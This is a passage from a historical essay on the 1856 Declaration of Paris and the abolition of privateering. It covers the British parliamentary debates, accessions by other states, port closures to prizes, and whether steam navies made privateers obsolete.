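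France had long wanted neutral ships to be safe because it expected to be weaker than Britain at sea. Piggott quotes a 1778 letter in which the French navy minister warned that if the English seized neutral ships, the navy's supplies for the next year would not get through. Lord Hardwicke, an opponent of the Declaration, pointed out that in the Crimean War France had manned its warships with seamen from its merchant fleet and let neutrals carry its trade. It could now do the same in a war against Britain. In return, France gave up its privateers and its old practice of confiscating neutral goods on enemy ships.

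Britain kept more than its critics admitted. Piggott disliked the Declaration's loose drafting, but his complaints show how much freedom it left to a strong navy. Because the text contained no list of contraband, Britain could still publish its own and add to it during a war. Article 4 required an "effective" blockade without settling what that meant. The Armed Neutralities had wanted the blockading ships to be stationary and close to the port, but an 1801 treaty between Britain and Russia had changed "and" to "or". That allowed a blockade by cruising squadrons, and British courts could go on using that standard. Britain could therefore still hurt an enemy's trade by counting ship timber as contraband and closing a coast with cruisers.

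The Duke of Argyll, another minister, went further and told the Lords that the old right to seize enemy goods on neutral ships was of little value compared with a blockade. The allies had blockaded the Russian ports, he said, and the trade that continued went overland to Prussia, where they could not have seized it even under the old rule. He was only partly right. Under that rule, a British cruiser could have seized Russian hemp that left the Prussian port of Memel on a neutral ship if a Russian merchant still owned it, but not if he had already sold it to a Prussian.

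### The debate in the House of Lords

On 22 May 1856 Colchester asked the Lords to regret that Britain had abandoned its right to take enemy goods from neutral ships. Neither he nor the Earl of Derby, the leader of the opposition, objected to the ban on privateering, and Derby said he would rejoice to see privateering abolished everywhere. They disputed whether the ban was an adequate return for the right Britain had given up.

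Clarendon told the House that the four articles had to be taken together. The abolition of privateering, he said, was "more than an equivalent" for a claim that Britain could not have sustained. This openly presented the articles as an exchange, but by his account Britain had given up very little, because the claim was already useless. Derby thought that other governments valued the claim far more highly. He imagined the Russian and Austrian delegates asking for instructions and being told by telegraph that their courts had searched for eighty years for a British minister who would surrender this point, and had found one at last.

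The Earl of Carnarvon argued that the abolition of privateering could not compensate Britain for its concessions, because President Pierce had declared in the middle of the war that the United States would not give up privateers. He added that Britain had made vast concessions for a document that was neither a treaty nor a convention but "something exceedingly vague and shadowy". Harrowby answered that Americans could not claim the protection of the Declaration if they would not give up privateering. Argyll agreed, and hoped that public opinion would persuade them to join.

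Hardwicke saw that these answers did not fit Clarendon's own case. Clarendon had argued that the Americans, with more than five million tons of shipping, would never submit to the old British rule, but Harrowby now said that Britain could go on applying it to them until they signed. Hardwicke was certain that they would not sign, because privateers were the main part of their defence, and he predicted that the Declaration would offend the country it was supposed to conciliate. Derby likewise complained that Britain had relaxed its law for everyone else and made a marked exception of the United States.

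The contradiction weakens Clarendon's public explanation more than Lemnitzer's. If Clarendon had only wanted to avoid a quarrel with the Americans, he would have offered them neutral rights without conditions, as Marcy had asked in 1854. But if he wanted them to give up privateers, he had a reason to withhold those rights for a time and accept some resentment.

Derby also denied that the ban especially favoured Britain. If every nation used privateers, he said, "none would gain more or suffer less than England", because the navy could protect British commerce. He would accept abolition as a gain for humanity, but not as compensation for what Britain had given up. He ended by calling the affair the "humiliating Clarendon Capitulation of Paris".

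The motion failed by 156 votes to 102. The Spectator concluded that the Lords shared "the common feelings of Englishmen". The vote is a poor guide to opinion on the exchange, since 114 of the 258 votes were proxies for absent peers, and a peer who approved of the Declaration could have had any of several reasons. Argyll made a better point about public support when he said that the opposition had raised the matter in the Lords because it would have had no chance in the Commons, where the commercial classes had more influence.

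Clarendon's speech is good evidence of the arguments he thought would persuade Parliament, but it cannot settle what motivated him in April. He was still in dispute with Washington and wanted the Americans to accede, so he would hardly have announced it if the treaty was aimed at them. He also insisted that Britain had acted under no compulsion, which is hard to reconcile with his warning in the same speech that it would have stood alone if it had refused.

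### Isolation, free trade and the French alliance

Clarendon's main public reason for giving up the old rule was fear of isolation. Derby replied that Britain had stood alone before and had kept it. Earl Grey thought this was bravado, and he had asked Stephen Lushington, the judge of the Admiralty Court, how the rule had worked. Lushington had practised in the prize courts during the wars with revolutionary France. He told Grey that when a court released a neutral's goods after a long delay, the owners of the ship and of any undisputed cargo received compensation in fewer than one case in five hundred. Sometimes the neutral had to pay costs. Grey believed that such treatment had helped to cause the American war of 1812.

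His evidence shows why a British government would hesitate to use the right again. But further temporary waivers would also have avoided isolation, and fear of isolation does not explain why Britain tied its promise to the abolition of privateering and kept the old rule for states that did not sign.

Other historians, among them William Malkin, Olive Anderson, Bernard Semmel and C. I. Hamilton, have explained Britain's decision by free-trade liberalism or the needs of the French alliance. The ninth edition of the Encyclopædia Britannica makes the simple free-trade argument that England had a paramount interest in keeping trade open in war as well as peace, and that a state that damaged its enemy's trade often damaged its own. Grey gave examples from the war with Napoleon. In its last two years, he said, Britain had bought French corn worth £2 million a year. Parliament had also banned the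 export of Peruvian bark, a medicine the French army was thought to need, but on the same day the government had licensed a London firm to send a cargo to the Continent, which earned the firm £30,000.

Hardwicke saw the recent war the opposite way. He estimated that Britain had paid Russia £17 million for its produce in two years of war, and so had helped it keep fighting. The two men disagreed about whether trade with an enemy was worth having, but both described a right that Britain had not managed to use fully. Free trade thus helps explain why ministers thought they could give up that right, and it also gave them a reason to protect merchants from privateers. It does less to explain Palmerston's condition, because a government that only wanted trade to flow would have had no reason to deny safe passage to American ships.

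Palmerston's speeches are weak evidence that Britain signed out of liberal conviction. According to The Spectator's *The Declaration of Paris* (1919), he spoke in Liverpool in 1856 in favour of protecting all private property at sea. In 1862 he told the Commons that giving up the power to seize enemy merchant ships would be "political suicide", and that further reflection had changed his mind. He may have been sincere both times, but the guarded despatch of 13 April is a better record of what he was willing to sign than a speech to a commercial city after the peace.

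Britain had to agree on a common rule with France in 1854 because the two were allies. The fighting was over by April 1856, but the alliance was still valuable, and Clarendon told the Lords that a shared maritime law would help to preserve it. This motive is hard to separate from Britain's concern about the United States, because a joint declaration also kept the Americans from drawing France into a separate treaty on neutral rights. The alliance alone would not have required a ban on privateering, but it made France the natural partner for one.

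The most likely explanation combines these motives. Britain lost little by giving up its claim to seize enemy goods on neutral ships, because after 1854 it could not easily have resumed the practice and many of its merchants did not want it to. Lemnitzer's argument explains why Britain asked for the end of privateering in exchange and why it denied the benefits to states that refused.

### An American war under the new rules

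The critics' best objection concerned a war with the United States, the war Britain had most reason to fear. Piggott held that Britain had surrendered two rights and got nothing for them, since the United States remained free to license privateers. An MP had already made this complaint in the Commons in 1875, according to an American despatch in the Office of the Historian's collection. The MP compared the right of search and the power to issue letters of marque to a bull's two horns, in a fable where wolves and bears ask the bulls to fight with only their teeth.

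Piggott tested the Declaration by working through the wars Britain might fight. He assumed that the old British rule still applied to any state outside the agreement, and asked for each war whether a British cruiser could take the enemy's goods from a neutral ship. The table sets out his cases, using France and Prussia as examples of signatories.

| Britain's enemy | Neutral carrier | Can Britain take the enemy's cargo from the neutral ship? | Can the enemy license privateers? |
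|---|---|---|---|
| France | Prussia | No | No |
| France | United States | Yes, in Piggott's reading | No |
| United States | France | Yes, in Piggott's reading; Derby feared otherwise | Yes |
| United States | Another state that had not signed | Yes | Yes |

In a war with France, the exchange would work reasonably well for Britain. French cargoes would be safe in Prussian ships, but France could not send out privateers. If American ships tried to carry the French trade, Britain could return to its old rule and seize French goods aboard them.

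A war with the United States was different because the United States had not signed the Declaration. Suppose a French ship carrying American cotton across the Atlantic meets a British cruiser. Britain owes the United States nothing, but France has signed, and the French captain will say that his flag covers the cargo. Piggott thought the condition about non-signatories had to defeat this claim, because otherwise the condition would mean nothing. Derby asked the government whether it would accept the claim. If Britain let the ship pass, American exports would continue under the French flag while American privateers attacked British merchantmen. If Britain took the cotton, it would be seizing enemy goods from a French ship, which it had promised France never to do again.

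No minister answered Derby's question in the debate. Either answer would have been damaging, and neither would have stopped any American privateers. The ban could protect British trade in that war only if it made privateering difficult for a country that had never agreed to it.

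## How the ban reached states that did not sign

The seven governments that signed the Declaration could not forbid an American or a Spanish shipowner to go privateering, but the terms they set for joining gave other governments a reason to renounce the practice. Shipowners whose governments did not join had more to fear from closed harbours, which the Declaration does not mention.

### The terms for joining

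As Palmerston had asked, the signatories promised in the *Declaration Respecting Maritime Law* to invite every state that had been absent from the congress to accede, meaning to join a treaty that others had drawn up. A government could do this by letter, without a conference or any bargaining over terms. In *How Instant and Universal International Law Is Born and How It Dies*, Lemnitzer (2022) traces the modern way of making universal law to this invitation. He argues that earlier treaties among many states had tried to put Europe in order, whereas this one was open to the whole world.

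The delegates had also made the four articles indivisible. A state had to accept all of them or none, and once it joined, it could not make any later agreement on neutral rights that did not rest on all four. This blocked the treaties through which the United States had been spreading the neutral rules without a ban on privateering. According to Piggott, France had been about to sign one and now could not. Russia, the Two Sicilies and Peru did sign American treaties, but they also accepted the Declaration.

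Piggott saw no logical connection between the four articles and complained that nobody had explained why they had to be accepted together. After his book was typeset, he found a memorandum that gives a tactical reason. When Portugal asked Clarendon whether to accept the American treaty, he advised it to insist that the United States give up letters of marque in return, because any naval power at war with the Americans would find an "enormous advantage" in such a ban. The Americans badly wanted neutral rights, and tying the articles together stopped individual states from granting those rights without also securing a ban on privateering.

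Palmerston's condition that the Declaration should bind its members only towards one another also made it safer to join. Chile, for example, had already joined when it went to war in 1865 with Spain, which had not. In an 1875 Commons debate that the American minister in London forwarded to Washington, a member said that Chile had used all the means of war whose loss the Declaration's critics deplored, and that everyone had accepted this (Schenck, in *General Schenck to Mr. Fish*). A government could therefore renounce privateers without giving them up against an enemy that still used them.

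### Why small trading states accepted

According to Lemnitzer's book, which Hattendorf reviewed, Vincent Rumpff, who represented the north German trading cities in Paris, urged the American minister there in 1854 to play on British fears of American privateers to win more concessions for neutrals. Two years later the Declaration offered those cities the same concessions directly. If Bremen joined and gave up its right to license privateers, which it had little prospect of using, its ships could carry French goods past British cruisers in any future war between Britain and France. If it stayed out, Britain could go back to seizing those goods.

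Belgium accepted the declaration on 6 June 1856, less than two months after the signing. The Senate of Bremen accepted on 11 June. In its letter, the Senate welcomed the principles as favourable to neutral interests and treated the four articles as inseparable. Bavaria and Baden followed in July, Chile in August and the Argentine Confederation on 1 October. Brazil, one of the slower states, accepted in March 1858.

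Count Walewski's report to the French emperor lists 38 adherents besides the seven signatories. (Piggott prints it with the date June 1856, which must be wrong, since the list includes Brazil.) The ban achieved less than this number suggests, because more than half of the names are German states or the German Confederation itself, and several of these states, such as Bavaria and Saxe-Meiningen, had no coast from which a privateer could sail. The accessions of Denmark, Sweden and Norway, the Netherlands, Portugal and the German port cities mattered more, because they had harbours and merchant fleets. In 1867, a British foreign secretary spoke of forty states that had adopted the rules, and lagen.nu now lists 65 parties.

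Spain and Mexico told France that they accepted the three articles on neutral trade but not the ban on privateering. Because states had to accept all four articles or none, Spain did not become a party until 1908 and Mexico until 1909. Their replies are the best evidence that bundling the articles changed what states agreed to, since at least these two governments would otherwise have accepted the neutral rights and kept privateering.

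The United States refused as well, but in July 1856 Secretary of State Marcy said that it would join if the powers also exempted all private property at sea, except contraband, from capture. This proposal, known as the Marcy amendment, put into treaty form what President Pierce had asked for in 1854, and it remained American policy until the Second Hague Peace Conference of 1907, according to *'That Moral League of Nations against the United States'*. It appealed to the same small traders that the Declaration had attracted. Brazil endorsed it in its letter of accession, and a campaign by the merchants of Bremen nearly isolated Britain, by Hattendorf's account. Italy accepted the principle in an 1871 treaty with the United States. Britain would not accept it, because its navy would lose one of its main uses if it could not capture enemy merchant ships.

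### What a privateer loses when ports close

A privateer on a long cruise needed harbours for food, water, coal and repairs, and somewhere to send the ships it captured. If a nearby neutral country admitted these prizes, a prize crew could deliver one in a few days, and the captors could sell it there. Otherwise, the crew had to sail it home, perhaps across an ocean that the enemy's navy was patrolling.

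Suppose an owner spends £10,000 fitting out a privateer, each prize sells for £4,000, and legal and selling costs take a tenth of the proceeds. These numbers and the others in the table are invented to show how the losses build up.

| | Neutral ports open | Neutral ports refuse prizes | Neutral ports refuse prizes and privateers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships captured | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Prizes that reach a market | 5 | 3 | 2 |
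| Proceeds of sale | £20,000 | £12,000 | £8,000 |
| Legal and selling costs | £2,000 | £1,200 | £800 |
| Cost of fitting out | £10,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Profit or loss | £8,000 profit | £800 profit | £2,800 loss |

When neutral ports are open, the enemy retakes one prize in six. When prizes must be sent home, it retakes half of them, and nearly all the profit disappears. If the privateer must also return home for coal or repairs, it spends less time hunting and the voyage makes a loss. Few owners would wait for a loss before giving up, because a profit of £800 is a poor return for risking a ship that could earn a safe income from freight.

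Closed ports could make private commerce raiding a bad investment even when the owner's government had never signed the Declaration, because private raiders had to sell what they captured. They gave merchants much less protection from raiders that a government paid for. A navy pays its crews wages, so its officers can burn a captured ship instead of selling it. The *Alabama*, a warship of the Confederacy (the southern states that seceded from the United States in 1861), did this to northern merchant ships. Sir William Harcourt, a lawyer and Liberal member, told the Commons in 1875 that this one ship had driven the whole trade of the United States into neutral vessels.

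### The wars of 1861, 1870 and 1898

Lemnitzer (2014) points out in *The Declaration of Paris and the American Civil War* that the American Civil War was the first major war under the new rules. Neither side had accepted them. The Confederacy had hardly any navy and invited applications for letters of marque. In August 1861 its Congress adopted the three articles on neutral trade but expressly kept the right of privateering, much as Spain and Mexico had done.

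By then the main European ports had already closed. According to Hansard, Lord John Russell, the foreign secretary, told the Commons on 3 June that Britain would not let either side's warships or privateers bring prizes into any harbour in the United Kingdom or its colonies. He said France would apply an ordinance of 1681, which allowed a privateer to shelter with a prize for no more than 24 hours and barred it from selling the prize. In 1862 the British government went further, with rules printed in The Gazette that forbade both sides to use British ports as bases or to obtain warlike equipment there. The version in *Neutrality Proclamation Text* also required their ships to get permission before entering Nassau or any other port in the Bahamas, which lie near the coast of the southern states.

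Britain did not regard Confederate privateers as criminals. *Law Officers to Foreign Office*, a letter of October 1861, records Russell's view that colonial authorities could not treat them as pirates merely because of their flag. According to Emerging Civil War's *Blockade, Privateering, and the 1856 Declaration of Paris* (2022), President Lincoln's government did call for captured privateersmen to be hanged as pirates, but held them as prisoners after the Confederate president, Jefferson Davis, ordered retaliatory executions.

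The closure of foreign ports to prizes hurt Confederate privateering. A report in the British correspondence that Piggott reprints describes the Confederate president and his government as "a good deal annoyed" that France, England and other nations would not allow the condemnation of prizes in their ports. Captors had to take their prizes into Confederate harbours instead, as Fandom's *Confederate privateer* explains, and the northern navy was blockading those harbours. Emerging Civil War attributes the decline of Confederate privateering to both the blockade and the European restrictions. It is hard to say how much each contributed, because each made the other more effective: a privateer could have sold its prizes in the Bahamas if there had been no restrictions, or in Charleston if there had been no blockade.

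When southern privateers began attacking its merchants during the Civil War, the United States dropped its demand for the Marcy amendment and offered to join the Declaration. Hattendorf notes that it withdrew the offer when it became clear that Britain and France would not attack the privateers. Lord Lyons, the British minister in Washington, concluded that the Americans had made the offer solely for its effect on the privateers. If he was right, their objection to the ban had depended on which side of a naval war they expected to be on.

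Prussia tested the wording of the ban in July 1870, at the start of its war with France. Its navy was much weaker than France's, and it invited shipowners to lend vessels to a volunteer fleet. The owners were to provide the crews, who would wear naval uniform and obey naval discipline, and the state would pay premiums for destroying French warships. France protested that this was privateering under another name. The British law officers thought the differences were substantial. The fleet never put to sea. In the Commons in 1875, Robert Bourke, a junior foreign minister, similarly contrasted volunteers under a commissioned officer with privateers "waging war for their own profit". The Declaration had defined neither. It had ended the licensing of privateers, but a state could still use private ships if it took responsibility for them.

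Bismarck's conduct later in the war showed that a state's respect for the rules could be conditional. Prussia had begun the war by invoking Marcy's principle, but when Bismarck came to believe that France had broken the Declaration, he decided that this justified unrestricted attacks on French trade.

In 1898 the United States and Spain, neither of which had signed the Declaration, went to war with each other. Before the end of April, the United States announced that it would not resort to privateering and would follow the other three articles. President McKinley said in his proclamation that the war should accord with "the present views of nations" and their recent practice. Spain declared that, as a non-party, it still had the right to issue letters of marque, but that "for the present" it would organise merchant ships as auxiliary cruisers under naval jurisdiction, which was similar to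 the Prussian plan. Neither country sent out privateers, although both had refused for more than forty years to renounce privateering.

### Why Britain did not withdraw

Many British politicians wanted to leave the Declaration. In 1867 the philosopher John Stuart Mill, then a member of the Commons, called the surrender of the right to seize enemy goods a national blunder, and thought Britain could repair it by formally withdrawing. On 13 April 1875 Alexander Baillie Cochrane proposed that the government withdraw. The House decided by 261 votes to 36 not to vote on his resolution. Schenck, the American minister, warned Washington not to take these figures as a measure of opinion, because he believed a direct vote would have shown much more support for leaving.

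The speeches support him. One member, Serjeant Simon, thought the Declaration disastrous but said that Parliament had failed to assert its rights for nineteen years and could not now demand withdrawal. William Forsyth argued that Britain should leave while it was at peace, because it would become more firmly committed every year.

Bourke replied for the government that Britain had given its word. In 1871, after Russia had repudiated the limits on its Black Sea fleet, the powers had declared that no state could free itself from a treaty without the consent of the others. Britain could hardly hold Russia to that principle and ignore it four years later. Like Clarendon, Bourke feared that returning to the old rule would turn neutrals into enemies. Harcourt quoted Lord Stanley, who had said as foreign secretary in 1867 that the forty states had joined mainly at Britain's urging. Because other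 states had been able to join, Britain would offend more governments by leaving.

States had to accept the Declaration's four articles together, which made withdrawal less attractive too. Cochrane chiefly wanted to recover the right to seize enemy goods, but his resolution would have cancelled all four articles and released France and Russia from their promise not to license privateers. Harcourt also expected Britain to be neutral more often than at war. Its merchants had prospered as carriers during the American and European wars since 1856, and if Britain revived the old right of seizure, any South American republic at war could use it against British ships.

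The last serious challenge to the Declaration came in the House of Lords on 21 May 1885. Lord Lamington cited a Commons committee of 1860, which had found that even a rumour of war made merchants prefer American and other neutral ships to British ones. The Declaration did harm British shipping in this way, but the committee had proposed exempting all private property from capture, the reverse of what Lamington wanted. According to Hansard, Lord Granville, the foreign secretary, replied that Britain had to keep its promise to the states that had joined, but owed nothing under the Declaration to the United States, Spain or any state that broke the rules. Lamington withdrew his motion.

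### What would have happened without the treaty

Many ports would probably have been closed to privateers even without the Declaration. The French ordinance was 175 years older, and Sweden and Denmark had shut their harbours to privateers two years before the Declaration. Russell justified the 1861 order by Britain's wish to observe strict neutrality, not by the Declaration. Neutrals already had reason enough to refuse prizes, because selling those of one side risked trouble with the other. At most the treaty made refusal easier, since a state that had renounced privateering would never need foreign ports for its own privateers' prizes.

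The treaty more plausibly changed what governments promised. Without it, France would probably have signed the American convention, other states would have followed, and neutral rights would have spread without a ban on privateering. Britain might have withdrawn its concession. The majority in the 1875 vote included members who disliked the Declaration but would not break an agreement with forty states. A temporary waiver like that of 1854 would not have given them that reason to hesitate.

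The ban's effect on how non-signatories behaved is harder to judge. McKinley's appeal to the views of nations suggests that by 1898 a government expected privateering to damage its relations with other states, even if it had signed nothing. But the United States and Spain could both put merchant ships under naval command, so they lost little by giving up letters of marque. The neutral rights that Britain had exchanged for the ban collapsed at the beginning of the First World War, as Lemnitzer notes. The great naval powers still did not go back to licensing privateers, though they would have had good reason to if the exchange of 1856 had been all that restrained them.

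## Steam warships, professional navies and the military value of privateers

The powers at Paris may have abolished privateering because steam warships and standing navies had already made privateers useless. If so, the signatories gave up nothing by agreeing to article 1, and later governments had no reason to revive the practice. This explanation fits the states with large navies fairly well, but it fails for the United States, whose privateers worried British ministers most.

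### Why privateers might have become useless

Under sail, a shipowner could turn a merchant ship into a privateer within weeks and fairly cheaply. Hillmann and Gathmann (2010), in *Overseas Trade and the Decline of Privateering*, give the example of the *Southwell* of Bristol. In 1746 its twelve owners paid £1,888 to fit it out for a four-month cruise with 24 carriage guns and 200 men.

Steam seemed to end the military value of privateers. A steam warship could chase a sailing raider through a calm or straight into the wind. To escape, the raider needed its own engine, which few private owners could afford to risk, and coal, which it could load only in port. In March 1898, Admiral Pascual Cervera, who commanded Spain's main fleet that year, wrote to the navy minister that privateering was "almost impossible on account of the character of modern vessels". Scott Wagner quotes the letter in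 an essay on the Spanish-American War.

State navies could also do more than privateers. *The Provision of Naval Defense in the Early American Republic* (Ross 2012) lists four wartime tasks for ships: supporting an invasion, preventing one, protecting the country's own trade and attacking the enemy's. Privateers did only the last, because captures were their only income. Ross borrows his explanation from the economist Alexander Tabarrok, who compares privateering to piecework. A government can pay by the piece when it can count the results, as it can with captured ships. It would struggle to set a price for a safe convoy or a prevented invasion, but it can order salaried officers to protect convoys and guard against invasion.

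Officers did not always obey those orders. In 1813 Captain Philip Broke of the Royal Navy weakened the blockade of Boston against his instructions, and this drew out an American frigate for a famous but unimportant duel. Even so, a government that could afford a large navy could use it against enemy trade as well as for other purposes, and had less need to license privateers.

### American captures in the War of 1812

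Crawford notes that the War of 1812 was the last in which the United States commissioned privateers. It offers good evidence of what they could do against a much stronger navy. Ross cites the historian Wade Dudley's estimate that in July 1812 the US Navy had 16 ships, while the Royal Navy had 98 in the Americas and another 555 elsewhere.

American warships captured about 250 vessels during the war, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Yes, Privateers Mattered* (2014). Privateers captured at least 1,200 and probably as many as 2,000. Nobody knows the exact number because the court records are scattered and incomplete, and privateers burned or ransomed some ships without bringing them in. Ross cites a lower estimate of 1,175 American captures, which the naval historian N. A. M. Rodger based on data from Lloyd's, the London insurance market. But Lloyd's list of losses omitted nearly 500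 vessels, apparently because they had sailed without insurance.

Britain had about 20,600 merchant ships in 1812, so 1,200 to 2,000 captures come to about 6 to 10 per cent of the fleet. Historians disagree about how much this hurt Britain. Andrew Lambert puts the loss at 7.5 per cent and calls the privateers "never significant", partly because Lloyd's did not raise its wartime insurance rates in 1814. The U.S. Naval Institute replies that by September 1814 Britain had been at peace with France for five months, so rates should have fallen, and American privateers were probably why they had not. This answers the insurance point well, but it does not show that the losses changed British policy. The Institute itself says only that they may have made the British less keen to continue the war.

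Dudley also collected a sample of 1,444 American prizes, which Ross arranges by date. The number taken each month was high in 1812 and fell until 1814, as British merchantmen sailed in convoy and the Royal Navy tightened its blockade of the American coast. It rose again in 1815, after some neutral European countries had begun to admit American prizes and Britain had reduced its fleet. In Baltimore, owners took out the most commissions in July 1812, and later peaks came in winter, when storms made it hard for blockading ships to stay in position. A strong navy could therefore make privateering less profitable without stopping it.

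Privateers could not replace a navy. They did nothing to lift the blockade, which slowly strangled the American economy, and nobody directed them to where they would have been most useful. The United States had to build warships on the Great Lakes, where control of the water decided whether either army could invade. But the blockade kept most of the navy's ocean-going ships in port. By the last year of the war, privateers were almost the only threat the country could still pose to Britain at sea.

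### Why British privateering declined

British privateering had collapsed by 1815, before steam had any part in naval warfare. To find out why, Hillmann and Gathmann sampled every tenth entry in the Admiralty's records of privateering commissions from 1689 to 1815, and matched the resulting 2,483 commissions with prize court judgments. They also collected 1,080 prize valuations, along with yearly figures for trade and navy size.

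Privateering did well for most of the period. Hillmann and Gathmann estimate that British privateers took about a fifth of French merchant ships in wartime, although they inferred the size of the French fleet from the records of one port, Nantes. In the war of 1702–13, the number of British privateers equalled 41 per cent of the merchant fleet. The table shows what happened after 1775.

| | 1775–83 | 1793–1802 | 1803–15 |
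|---|---|---|---|
| Privateers as a share of the British merchant fleet | 36% | 18% | 9% |
| Share of privateers that were specialised raiders | 30% | 12% | 9.7% |
| Navy seamen for each seaman on merchant ships and privateers | 1.71 | 1.96 | 1.12 |

The remaining privateers were traders that carried cargo and took a prize if they happened to meet one. The expected revenue from a commission, meaning the chance of a capture multiplied by the median value of a prize, fell from £4,924 in the Seven Years' War to £237 in the Napoleonic War, in 1700 prices. The £237 would have paid about an eighth of the cost of fitting out the *Southwell*. These figures exaggerate the decline for a specialised raider, however, because by the Napoleonic War most commission holders were not looking for prizes.

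Hillmann and Gathmann argue that privateering declined because merchants found better uses for their ships. British overseas trade grew quickly after 1783, so an owner who went raiding gave up more income from freight. French trade shrank, so he also had fewer ships to catch. To test this, they compared the number of privateers in each year of war with the volume of British and French trade and the size of the Royal Navy. There were more privateers when France traded more, and fewer when Britain did. The sample had about one fewer privateer for every four ships the navy added.

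From these results they calculate that changes in trade explain 54 per cent of the decline after 1783, and the growth of the Royal Navy 16 per cent. These percentages look unreliable because the calculation in the 2010 draft comes to about 54 ships, which they treat as 54 per cent, although they give the decline as 80 ships to 40. If they calculated the navy's share in the same way, trade still explains more than three times as much of the decline. In the abstract of the 2011 published version, they are more cautious and attribute the decline as much to the growing maritime economy as to British naval power.

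The two causes are also hard to separate. Ross points out that Britain's war with France had greatly weakened the French merchant fleet by 1798, so part of what the study counts as an effect of trade was probably caused by the navy. Hillmann and Gathmann themselves find that after 1784 a larger Royal Navy made British slave ships less likely to be captured, which made ordinary trade safer and more attractive. They have better evidence that the navy did not simply take the privateers' sailors. That should have raised the ratio of navy seamen to privately employed seamen, but the ratio was lower in the Napoleonic War than in any earlier war they compared.

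American experience suggests that the value of privateers depended on the enemy. In 1798 the United States began an undeclared naval war with France, and Congress authorised privateers. According to Ross, they captured no French ships because so few French merchantmen were at sea. In the War of 1812, with much the same kind of ships, American privateers took more than a thousand British vessels. A country with a weak navy could still make good use of privateers in 1812 if its enemy had a large merchant fleet, and Britain's was far larger by 1856.

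### Steam in 1856

By 1856 navies were switching quickly to steam, but most merchant ships were still sailing vessels, as Lemnitzer notes in *'Catching Brother Jonathan in the Trap which He Laid for Us'*. A steam engine therefore made it much easier for a privateer to catch merchantmen, which was how it earned its money. The argument that steam made privateers obsolete is based only on the greater difficulty of escaping warships. Clarendon told the UK Parliament in May 1856 that a faster merchantman could get away when both ships depended on the wind, but that most British trade would now be "absolutely at the mercy of a privateer moved by steam, however small".

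Clarendon had reason to exaggerate the danger because he was defending an agreement he had signed, but others in Britain also thought a ban was valuable. Wagner quotes the government's legal adviser J. D. Harding, who told Queen Victoria that abolition would be "of peculiar value to Great Britain", especially in a war with the United States. In March 1854, the Liverpool Chamber of Commerce had called on Britain to renounce privateering. Its members owned and insured the kind of ships that privateers attacked, so they probably still considered privateers a threat.

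The later career of the *Alabama*, which had an engine as well as sails, supports Clarendon's fear of steam raiders. But the *Alabama* was a naval ship, so its success does not show whether a private owner could have profited from a steam raider, especially when neutral ports were closed to prizes.

Britain gave up its claim to enemy goods on neutral ships in return for the ban. This suggests that privateers still had military value, since a government would not normally give up anything to remove a useless weapon, but the evidence is weakened because Britain could no longer easily enforce the claim. The American refusal is stronger evidence, because the United States kept its privateers even though this meant turning down neutral rights it had long wanted. The prospect of war with Britain that spring had given it good reason to consider their value carefully.

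President Pierce had defended privateers by pointing to the size of the European navies. Crawford adds that Pierce's government did not want a large navy of its own because it would burden taxpayers and endanger liberty. The United States had decided not to pay for the guns and engines of a modern navy, so they could not replace its privateers.

### Private ships and crews in 1898

Cervera claimed that modern ships had made privateering almost impossible. Wagner takes him to have meant that private citizens could not crew such ships, and responds with a later example from the 1898 war between the United States and Spain. The US Navy took over four transatlantic liners from the International Navigation Company that could make 21 knots, faster than nearly all of the navy's large warships. Naval officers commanded the liners, but their regular peacetime crews ran them.

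One of the liners, the *Harvard*, found Cervera's squadron off Martinique. Another, the *St. Louis*, cut Spanish telegraph cables and landed troops in Cuba. Together the liners captured several Spanish vessels, and their officers and private crews received prize money for them. A Spanish artillery captain, Severo Gómez Núñez, thought there was "no doubt" that the American use of private ships was privateering.

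The captain of the *St. Louis* reported that the ship had spent six weeks at sea without taking on coal. A large liner therefore depended much less on nearby ports than the general argument about steam suggests, although a small privateer could not have carried that much fuel.

Wagner also looks at the Naval Militia, volunteers from coastal states who made up almost the whole crew of some auxiliary cruisers. Many had professional jobs ashore. Officers complained that they lacked sea experience and knew little of shipboard routine, and the captain of the *Yosemite* locked up 28 of them for alleged drunkenness. Other captains found them reasonably efficient after a few weeks. Wagner concludes that they would have served about as well as the crews of eighteenth-century privateers.

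He makes a good case that private ships and crews could still fight, which refutes the claim that steam made private crews useless. But he does not show that private owners would have gone to war at their own expense, since the navy armed the liners, chose their tasks and had bases near Cuba. His evidence therefore does little to refute the economic part of the argument that privateering was obsolete.

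### How the United States came to rely on its navy

The title of a 2007 article by Nicholas Parrillo, cited in Lemnitzer's *Introduction* (2014), refers to the "de-privatization of American warfare". Most of this change happened after the Declaration of Paris. Crawford notes that during the Civil War the United States relied on a large navy and looked more favourably on a belligerent's right to stop trade. Del Dotto (2018) places the navy's technical and professional modernisation between 1865 and 1898, when steel replaced wood, steam replaced sail, and officers began to study at new institutions such as the Naval War College.

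American naval thinking changed too. In *The Influence of Sea Power upon History* (1890), the naval officer Alfred Thayer Mahan argued that commerce raiding had never decided a war between two modern navies. He still wanted to use it, and in the same year he drew up a war plan that would have armed every American ship fast enough to attack enemy trade. The aim was to make the enemy scatter its warships so that the American battle fleet could defeat those that remained together. Mahan later opposed his country's old demand for the protection of private property at sea, because he thought a policy suited to a weak navy no longer made sense for a strong one.

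Congress abolished prize money in 1899. It had long paid sailors less than soldiers on the ground that sailors could earn prizes, and it now made their pay roughly equal. The United States kept its legal right to license privateers until 1961, when it implicitly gave up that right by ratifying a United Nations convention that defines a warship as a ship under a commissioned naval officer. Until the country entered the Second World War in December 1941, its governments insisted that any ban on privateering also protect private property from navies. According to Crawford, the delay in giving up the right had nothing to do with plans to use privateers again, at least after the First World War.

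The professional American navy came too late to explain the agreement of 1856, but it helps explain why the United States could go to war in 1898 without privateers, even though it had never signed the Declaration.

### What the naval powers gave up

Britain's navy was already strong enough in 1856 to make privateers unnecessary. Specialised raiders had almost disappeared from the British merchant fleet two generations earlier, and the navy's warships could capture enemy merchant ships as well as blockade ports and escort convoys. Privateers would also have competed with the navy for trained men. Hillmann and Gathmann report that between 11 and 14 per cent of British seafarers served on privateers in the war years 1744, 1757 and 1781. France gave up more, because its navy was weaker than Britain's and it had used privateers heavily in earlier wars, but it too had a large fleet that could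 attack trade.

These states could therefore stop licensing privateers with little loss and still gain from a ban, because other countries' privateers remained dangerous to them. The United States, as Pierce had objected, had no large navy to rely on instead.

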